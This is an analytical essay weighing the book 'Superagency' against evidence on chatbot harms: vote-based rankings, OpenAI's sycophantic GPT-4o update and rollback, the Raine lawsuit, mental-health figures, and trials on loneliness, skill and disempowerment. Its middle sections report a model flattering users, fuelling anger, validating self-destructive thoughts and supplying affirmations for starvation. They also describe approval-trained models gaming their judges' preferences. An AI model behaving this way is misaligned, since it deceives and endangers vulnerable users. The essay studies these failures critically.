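Public votes are good evidence of which of two answers people prefer. Those preferences reflect a lot of what matters in a chatbot, including whether it understands a badly worded question, writes clearly in Korean or refuses a harmless request. Failures like these are common and users notice them at once, and a developer whose models keep losing votes over them has a strong incentive to improve.

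Votes in these rankings depend partly on what voters have come to expect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters increasingly said both answers were bad. In fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 started out harsher than those in 2023. But during 2024, when there were the most votes, people chose the stronger model as often as before.

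So comparisons are fairly stable while absolute approval drifts. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some old models in circulation as a fixed reference, which removed most of the drift in their data. Without that reference, a developer that relies on complaints could mistake rising expectations for a fault, or miss a real decline because it was used to hearing that the product had got worse.

Rare harms have almost no effect on a chatbot's ranking. In early 2024 the average model on Arena had about 8,000 votes. If a model gives dangerously wrong advice once in 100,000 conversations, as in the earlier example, there is roughly an 8% chance that the fault would appear at least once in that many votes. Even with unlimited votes, and with every voter recognising the danger, the fault would lower the model's rating by less than a hundredth of a point. The margins of error in the Cohere experiment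 were around 20 points. A developer could raise the rating far more by adding bullet points than by fixing the advice.

Voters also can't be relied on to catch some dangers. Someone who wants help with a weapon will prefer the model that gives it, and the people the weapon could harm don't vote on the answer. Chiang and colleagues screen for unsafe content, which made up about 3% of requests, but the screening protects the site and doesn't measure how safely each model responds. A persuasive falsehood can win because readers can't tell it is false, which is also why it is dangerous. Users may even reward a harmful quality, as OpenAI discovered with its flattering ChatGPT update.

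Public votes can also miss harms that appear later. Visitors vote within minutes of reading an answer, but someone who follows bad tax advice may not hear from the tax office for a year. By then Arena may have retired the model, and visitors can't change old votes. Specialists can test for some of these harms directly, by deliberately asking for dangerous help or checking tax answers against the law, and they can publish the results as openly as Arena does. Hoffman and Beato's argument for continual testing is much stronger for these tests than for public votes, although someone has to think of a harm before writing a test for it.

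## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because the new version flattered users. The episode is an unusually direct test of the argument in *Superagency* that broad public access makes AI safer. A huge number of people used the faulty model, users complained, and OpenAI corrected it. But OpenAI had also trained the model on user approval, which probably helped cause the flattery.

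AI researchers call the fault *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a model's pattern of seeking human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge its answers without improving the answers. Flattery is the mild form, and OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

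### Training on approval

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, the company adjusted the model by scoring its answers, as it had with the first ChatGPT. Each score combined several *reward signals*, such as whether the answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it, and OpenAI decided how much each signal counted.

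For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people tend to click soon after reading an answer, when praise is pleasant and they have not yet acted on it. If praise gets slightly more thumbs-up than honest criticism does, training pushes the model to praise even users who would have been better off with criticism, whether or not anyone at the company intends this.

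Some invented numbers show how easily it can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share *w* of the total, the scores are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The candid answer scores higher when *w* is below one third. It leads by 0.74 to 0.66 at *w* = 0.2 but trails by 0.68 to 0.72 at *w* = 0.4. Two changes that each raised *w* by 0.2 would therefore look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

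OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them. The April update combined several, including changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

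### A model that passed its tests

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on the model, had experienced staff talk to it at length and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but sycophancy can also affect users who mean no harm.

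The trial with users was an *A/B test*, in which some people get the new version, others keep the old one, and the developer compares the results. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a trial that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved, so the good result was much weaker evidence of improvement than it seemed.

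Rare harms barely affect the results of an A/B test, just as they barely affect Arena's rankings. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a trial with 10,000 typical users would include about 15 such people. Even if the new model served all of them badly, the share of satisfied users would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against favourable numbers, and it launched the model because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. A company that cancelled a launch over every remark this vague would release very little, but OpenAI could have delayed a change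 of personality for a week or two, with almost no harm to anyone, while it asked the testers what they meant.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it had reached all users by Friday. OpenAI did not announce it beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon noticed and complained. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them.

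By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model. The change quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the first users received the update, and the complete withdrawal after about five.

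The episode is a strong example of the rapid correction that Hoffman and Beato describe. OpenAI's own checks had failed, but the public exposed the problem within days, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone because it hosted it. The company also promised to block launches over faults in behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, to test for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try an early version first. It also recognised, as it could not have from an unreleased model, that many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

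The argument against the launch is that this lesson came from exposing the public to harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and most of them had not volunteered to test anything. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people followed bad advice that weekend. The number may have been small, but if one weekly user in a million came to serious harm, that would be 500 people.

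OpenAI also didn't need the public to discover this fault. It knew about sycophancy, had written a rule against it, and could have tested for it by giving the model some bad ideas and counting how often it praised them. After the rollback, it began adding such tests to its launch process. Although the episode is good evidence that the developer of a hosted chatbot can quickly repair a conspicuous fault, it does little to show that releasing the model was a reasonable way to find it.

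The feedback that ended the trouble was also different from the clicks that caused it. A click records only whether someone liked an answer, while a written complaint can explain that the answer was pleasant but wrong. In its first account, OpenAI thanked the people who had "spoken up". Collecting more clicks and giving them more weight in training would probably have made the model worse. The method of *Superagency* works much better when developers read what users write than when they simply train on what users approve of.

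### The Raine family's lawsuit

OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery by restoring the previous version. But people also accused earlier versions of GPT-4o, then or soon after, of causing slower and much more serious harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Their case is about GPT-4o in general, so the April rollback did not resolve it.

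In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months made it his closest confidant. They say it validated his most self-destructive thoughts, gave him information about suicide methods and drew him away from his family. They argue this was the predictable result of OpenAI's design, which combined a lasting memory for personal details with human-like warmth and a strong tendency to agree.

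The Raines also blame two changes to OpenAI's rules. Until May 2024, they say, the company instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. It then told the model to let users feel heard and stay in the conversation, but not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The parents allege that Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

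Keeping such a conversation open is defensible, since a flat refusal may leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. But the user's safety then depends on the model answering well through thousands of messages. A model that habitually agrees with users is badly suited to that, because a person in despair needs it to challenge their thinking.

Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the October amendment changed the family's case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family is also suing for mandatory age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm.

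OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its court filing, the company called the death a tragedy. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. These points matter, but they do not settle the question. Telling someone to seek help may do little good if other answers undermine that advice, and a chatbot can still worsen the condition of someone who is already ill.

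The case is now part of a larger proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge was appointed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft, whose board Hoffman is about to leave, is also a defendant.

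In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe further suits that eight state attorneys general filed separately on 14 October. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Lawyers for private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day and expect them to join the California proceeding. The legal liability that Hoffman favours may eventually push developers to make their products safer, but the court was still organising the lawyers almost sixteen months after Adam Raine's death.

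### Estimates of users in distress

A lawsuit can provide close detail about one person's conversations, but it cannot show how common such conversations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives estimates of this as percentages. The percentages represent large numbers of people, because Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

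| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. The numbers are also uncertain because rare conditions are hard to count. OpenAI has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases. If such a system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who showed no signs of distress, it would add about 800,000 people to the count, more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. It would also miss some people who were in danger. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

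The estimates do not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many in distress. Some of them probably turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and others may find it helpful. Whatever the cause of their distress, a mistake in how ChatGPT answers people in crisis could affect more than a million of them in a week. This risk justifies testing those answers carefully, even though these users are a tiny share of the total.

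### Safeguards and their measured effects

By October 2025 OpenAI had launched parental controls, made crisis hotlines easier to reach, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. The larger change was retraining GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model. For this OpenAI used the work of more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's responses or rated their safety.

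OpenAI then estimated how often the new model broke the company's guidelines in recent real conversations, compared with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers in difficult conversations with those of GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fall in failing answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
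|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% |

These are substantial improvements, though a 65% fall still leaves about a third of the failing answers. The two columns use different baselines and conversations, so the gap between them does not prove that OpenAI's own system was too lenient. The clinicians' column is still the better guide to clinical quality, though an imperfect one, because clinicians who rated the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

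OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. The share of answers that met its guidelines rose from 27% for the August model to 92% in the test on severe mental health symptoms, and from 77% to 91% in the test on suicide and self-harm. The company chose these cases because its models handled them badly, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. It also reported more than 95% reliability in a new set of long conversations, where its safeguards had previously been weaker.

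OpenAI chose the definitions, ran the detection system and published the results, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. All of these figures also measure the quality of answers, not whether fewer people died, went to hospital or lost touch with their friends.

The dispute over the safeguards continued in 2026. In the October suits, Bernard and Hendrix report, the state attorneys general complain that some of OpenAI's protections are easy to get around. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) describes a November suit in which Oregon alleges that age checks and parental controls were inadequate. These accusations don't measure how well the October 2025 changes worked, and OpenAI can contest them in court. But a chatbot can give better answers on a test and still have weak protections for a teenager who lies about their age.

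### Why the slower harm took longer to find

OpenAI made its first correction to the April update in about three days, but it published its measurements of the wider mental health problem more than 17 months after GPT-4o's launch. It had already tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it did not add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for new models until October 2025.

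The April fault was easy to notice because it changed almost everyone's chatbot at once. People could compare its answers with the previous week's and with their friends'. Dependence on a chatbot grows gradually and in private, and it affects a small share of users. Adam Raine's parents, for example, found his chatbot conversations only after he died. The people most at risk may also like the chatbot best, and so have the least reason to complain.

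The Raines' complaint also suggests a less innocent reason for the delay, alleging that OpenAI's own systems tracked their son's decline but did nothing to stop it. If that is true, the company already had the warning that public use is supposed to provide, but lacked a procedure, or enough willingness, to act on it. More users would not have helped, but requiring a trained person to review the most serious warnings might have. At this scale, that would take many reviewers, who would have to read some very private conversations.

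For slow harms, OpenAI's work in October is a better model than the April rollback. The company defined what it was looking for, searched real conversations, asked clinicians what a good answer would be, and measured the results after changing the model. This work relied on conversations from broad public use, which partly supports Hoffman and Beato. But OpenAI did not need a lawsuit or a wave of complaints to begin, and it could have started much earlier with the conversations it already had.

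## Whether wide use gives people more control: the reviews and the evidence

Hoffman and Beato expect people who use AI to gain agency, and with it more control over their lives. But someone can have access to a chatbot and benefit from it without gaining control. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a message breaking off his engagement. He has access, and he benefits if the message spares him an unpleasant evening. He has gained control only if the message says what he really thinks and sending it was his own decision. The book's critics mostly grant that AI is available and convenient, but doubt that it gives people control.

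### How reviewers received the book

The venture capitalist Brad Feld, in *Reid Hoffman's Superagency*, called the book "spectacular" and a must-read for people without a technical background. The Jarango review of Hoffman and Beato praises the historical precedents and the idea of writing rules after experiments have shown how a technology behaves. It also lists four principles from the book: designers should aim for human agency; where they do, sharing data can empower people instead of controlling them; innovation and safety support each other; and the benefits of AI compound as more people use it. But the reviewer also says AI differs from earlier inventions in its "capacity to sidestep human decision-making". The historical examples are least helpful on that point, because a printing press could not choose what to print.

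Kirkus was much harsher about Hoffman and Beato, accusing them of false dichotomies and hasty generalisations and calling the book "largely sophomoric". Its main example is a passage where they compare rules for large language models with laws against robbery, which they say make a mugging less likely but can't guarantee that it won't happen. Kirkus objects that the two fields have very different risks. A worse problem is that the comparison supports the case for regulation. Laws against robbery are worth having even though muggings still happen, and if rules for AI would also reduce harm without ending it, that is a reason to have them.

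Hoffman has accepted a version of the charge that he oversimplifies, at least about the steam engine. He could fairly object that Kirkus overstates his hostility to regulation, since he wants early rules against catastrophic misuse. The complaint about false choices is harder to answer when it comes to agency. A school could provide a chatbot that gives hints and withholds answers, instead of banning chatbots or giving every pupil the standard one. Which chatbot the school provides may matter more than whether it adopts AI at all.

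Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University reverses the book's subtitle in his Future of Being Human essay, *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, asking what could possibly go wrong as "we prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI. Scholars who favour *responsible innovation* want developers to anticipate harms, examine their own assumptions, consult the people a product will affect, and change their plans in response. Hoffman and Beato can reply that iterative deployment is a way of changing plans, and that broad access lets developers consult millions of people. But developers would be consulting them after launch, and mostly as customers. The Digital Speaker's *AI Without a Safety Net*, a blog post that recommends Maynard's essay, adds that some mistakes, such as bias in automated decisions, may be irreversible.

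Other critics worry about what people give up. In the Washington Examiner's *Beware the tech overlord's promise of 'enlightenment' through AI* (2025), the novelist Sam Buntz attacked Hoffman's op-ed "A.I. Will Empower Humanity". Hoffman had imagined an AI that detects that your stress falls more after a video game than after a walk, or warns you that you have only a 10% chance of getting past page 6 of a book. Buntz replied that such an AI would have access only to the self people display online, and that people would be surrendering their inner judgment along with their data. Hoffman had already argued in the op-ed that people may lose something more fundamental by holding back their appetite for reason in favour of hunches and "faulty mental shortcuts".

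Hoffman is right that information does not remove a choice, because someone who hears about page 6 can still buy the book. But the AI bases its forecast on what the reader used to like. Readers who always follow its forecasts will miss the books that would have changed their taste, and no data will show that the forecasts were wrong.

People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* comes closest to asking whether wide use gives people more control. The reviewer admires the history in the book but asks whether people are "mistaking convenience for empowerment" when they delegate decisions just to get their work done. The reviewer also wanted more about social media, which brought loneliness and compulsive use, and about how AI might concentrate wealth and power. Hoffman answers this kind of worry in *The Techno-Humanist Compass* by claiming that technologies that seem dehumanising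 at first "usually end up being exactly the opposite". The publication Every reports a more careful version of the claim, that technology tends to increase people's agency, especially if they know how to use it well.

Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Buntz thought the op-ed read a bit like an advertisement, Kirkus called the book's ideas "industry-friendly", and KQED, in a much friendlier introduction, described Hoffman as a "longtime booster and investor" in AI. Hoffman replies that he invests in the technology because he believes in it. Neither the charge nor the reply shows whether AI increases agency. Experiments provide better evidence, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote two of the studies whose results are awkward for their employers.

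### Loneliness and dependence

Someone who can't comfortably do without a chatbot has less choice about using it. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI studied this kind of dependence in a large trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which varied by format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life.

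On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is good evidence of what chatbots do, because everyone in the trial used one, and holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though the advantage faded with longer daily use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent.

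In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT longest each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. But no one was assigned to heavy use, so lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and the overall average was just over five minutes, so the trial is better evidence about a short daily habit than about talking to a chatbot all evening.

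*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that took AI away instead of supplying it. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and they also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

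The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to make a typical person less lonely than roughly 54% of the group. They also met more people in person, and the researchers found no significant change in how long they worked. Some said they asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of asking a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI were still less lonely. By then they also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, which would move a typical person to about the 57th percentile.

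Of the outcomes measured in these trials, felt autonomy is about the closest to agency in Hoffman and Beato's sense, and giving up AI increased it. Hoffman has suggested that if few users notice AI taking away their agency, that is some evidence against the worry. This trial shows why asking users may not be enough, since they may notice a loss only after living without the product for a while.

The result is still far from conclusive. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main experiment, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and only 442 people answered the later follow-up. The comparison could mislead if those who dropped out differed from those who stayed, although a second statistical method that adjusted for dropouts gave similar estimates at the end of the two weeks. Participants also knew which group they were in. The trial excluded anyone unwilling to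 give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed many of the people who benefit most from it. Giving up AI did not measurably improve mood or general well-being. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend abstaining and would prefer assistants that encourage contact between people.

Trials of chatbots meant for company or support give milder results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which students with an app called Flourish did slightly better on loneliness and belonging than students without it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), however, links sustained companionship with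 lower well-being, through less contact with people. An app designed to support students' well-being may well have a different effect from a general assistant that gradually gives them fewer reasons to call a friend.

### Skill

People also lose some control if they can no longer do something important without help. Two groups of researchers gave people AI, then took it away and tested how well they managed without it. The two groups reached opposite conclusions.

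Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let students in a randomly chosen half of the rooms use AI, and about 70% of those students did. Everyone then took a test without help, and another a week later.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. For some participants in the fraction experiments, a chatbot that already had the answers appeared beside the problems. After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

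| Trial | Unaided test | Score with earlier access to AI | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Contractor and Reyes | One week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, first fraction experiment | Immediately | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | Immediately | 71% | 77% |

The second fraction experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. This probably left more weak participants in the AI group and exaggerated its disadvantage. The second experiment excluded people based on a short test beforehand, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference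 could easily be due to chance.

How people used the AI explains much of the disagreement between the trials. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. In the essay experiment, most of the students who used AI had it explain things, as a tutor would. The few who had it write for them submitted better essays on the day, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it.

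These differences are suggestive but not proof, because people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. But other studies show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional programmers who used AI to learn a new tool saved no significant time and scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Those who delegated the work seemed to learn the least. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who could get cheap AI help with logic puzzles improved less than people with none, though the statistical evidence is weak.

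*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI-style practice improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who qualified for elite contests. If the best programmers use AI to practise harder while others use it to avoid practice, the same access will widen the gap between them. Giving everyone in a country a chatbot could then help mostly its ablest students, so Hoffman's remark about knowing how to use technology well becomes an important condition.

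The design of the two main trials also matters. Students in the essay experiment had a fixed time to study, so they could not use AI to finish early and go out, as they could at home. The people doing fractions had no reward for correct answers and no particular reason to keep trying. There is some support for Hoffman's trust in experience, because students who had been allowed AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while students without AI overestimated it.

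Losing a skill does not always reduce control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS has lost nothing that matters to living by their own values. This is a good defence of the book's "informational GPS". Doing fractions is probably a similar skill. Judging whether an argument is sound is different, because people need that skill to decide when to trust the AI.

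### Judgment

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, propose a stricter test than agency. In their view, a person loses power in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Someone who acts very effectively on a false belief has plenty of agency in the ordinary sense but little control over the outcome.

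Researchers used AI to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, they found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, usually because Claude enthusiastically confirmed what the user already thought. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Some people asked Claude to write romantic messages for them word for word, apparently sent them, and came back for the next. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

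At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Most of those would only have had the potential to mislead someone. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted and acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. But they could see only single conversations, and people who act on bad advice often don't come back to report it. They also relied on Claude to rate its own conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is less impressive because the scale had only four levels.

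Their most troubling result for *Superagency* is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. OpenAI's flattering update showed how training on approval can go wrong. In this case, a company that keeps adjusting its chatbot to what users like could make it steadily better at taking over their decisions. But Sharma and colleagues allow that users may have liked these conversations because people sometimes want to defer to somebody, as patients do to doctors.

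*Tailored to you* (2026) summarises research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But there is also some evidence that people judge AI advice critically. In another experiment, few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This result is more reassuring about poorly argued advice than about advice that is wrong but well argued.

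*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with an AI agent or in a written journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their plans. This result alone doesn't show whether they lost control or gained it. The agent may have talked some of them out of a good plan, or helped others see that they had never really wanted the career they planned. To find out, researchers would have to ask them again some years later.

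### Raskin and the duty of care

Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, believes that companies' incentives will decide how these products affect people. He argued on Hoffman's podcast, in an episode the Center republished as *FEED DROP*, that the more a product knows about its users, the better it can both serve and exploit them. A business that profits from engagement will therefore use what it knows to keep people engaged. Social media companies competed for attention, and Raskin expects AI companies to compete for intimacy, because a chatbot can take the place of a friend.

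Raskin calls this an unfair fight because one person's self-control has to withstand thousands of engineers and a computer that has learned from billions of other people. Doctors and lawyers also know far more than their clients, but they have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest. Raskin wants technology companies to have the same duty. For social media, he also suggests a new democratic institution that would rank companies by the harm they do and slow the worst ones' pages by a fraction of a second. Amazon reportedly lost 1% of its revenue for every tenth of a second of delay, so companies would have a strong reason to do less harm.

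Hoffman agreed that some people become worse versions of themselves online, but he thinks engagement can be good or bad. He noted that critics said similar things about television, which also produced many good things. He generally favours using game techniques to encourage productive interaction, and he asked Raskin what sort of engagement would be better for people. He also warned against assuming that everyone would otherwise be doing something nobler, since they might, for example, be bored on a fishing trip.

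He added that OpenAI did not yet have an engagement business model. Raskin replied that a company's valuation rises with its number of users, which helps it buy more chips and hire better staff. Hoffman accepted that engagement adds to the value of the company's shares. This concession means that selling subscriptions does not remove the incentive Raskin fears. It may weaken it, though, since a subscriber who uses ChatGPT all night costs OpenAI more to serve than one who gets an answer and stops.

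They disagreed about how to weigh the worst cases. Hoffman suspects that chatbots have prevented more suicides than they have caused, because they are available at eleven at night to someone who is depressed. He compared them to a vaccine that harms five people in a million and saves 5,000. The figures were illustrative, and the comparison assumes that chatbots save many more people than they harm, which nobody has yet shown. Regulators approve vaccines after trials that measure both harms and benefits, but nobody outside the companies can yet measure either for chatbots. Raskin made this point, adding that companies avoid looking because the answer could make them liable. Hoffman said he agreed "1000%" that companies should have to answer a set list of questions, at first perhaps only to the government. He also supports stricter rules for children, who are less able to make considered decisions.

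A duty of care would need a definition of the user's interest. A workable duty would probably have to use outcomes like those in the trials, such as whether students can do the work alone afterwards or whether people still see their friends. Approval can't define the user's interest if people like the conversations that mislead them. Time spent is not much better, since it doesn't distinguish an hour of tutoring from an hour of flattery. Companies could run outcome trials on their own products far more cheaply than any university can.

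### Gradual disempowerment

Even if AI helped every user, people could still lose control collectively. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, but they have more influence when somebody needs their cooperation.

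If AI can do almost all of the work, that need disappears. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision will lose to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Workers will see less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes them easier to replace. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies will have less reason to care what its citizens want. Those companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so one loss of influence makes the next more likely. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any AI system rebels or that anybody plans the result.

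Some invented numbers show how good choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose each of 100 people gains 3 points of well-being by delegating their work to AI, and each person who delegates also changes everyone's well-being, including their own, by *s* points. If all of them delegate, each person ends up with

3 + 100*s*

Superagency is the case in which *s* is positive. At *s* = 0.1, everyone gains 13 points. Gradual disempowerment is the case in which *s* is negative because each decision slightly weakens everybody's bargaining power. At *s* = −0.1, everyone loses 7 points. Delegating still makes sense for each person, who gains 3 points from it and loses only 0.1. Someone who refuses while the other 99 delegate loses 9.9 points instead of 7.

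This is a problem for Hoffman's view of who should decide. When Fortune asked him about the idea that everyone should decide together about AI, he replied that he had never seen that happen. He said people have a right to build products and others have a right to adopt them, and that apart from things like cigarettes and opioids, "broadly, the market can choose". The market is good at revealing whether people want to delegate, but it can't reveal whether they would rather live in a world where everyone had delegated, because no individual can buy that.

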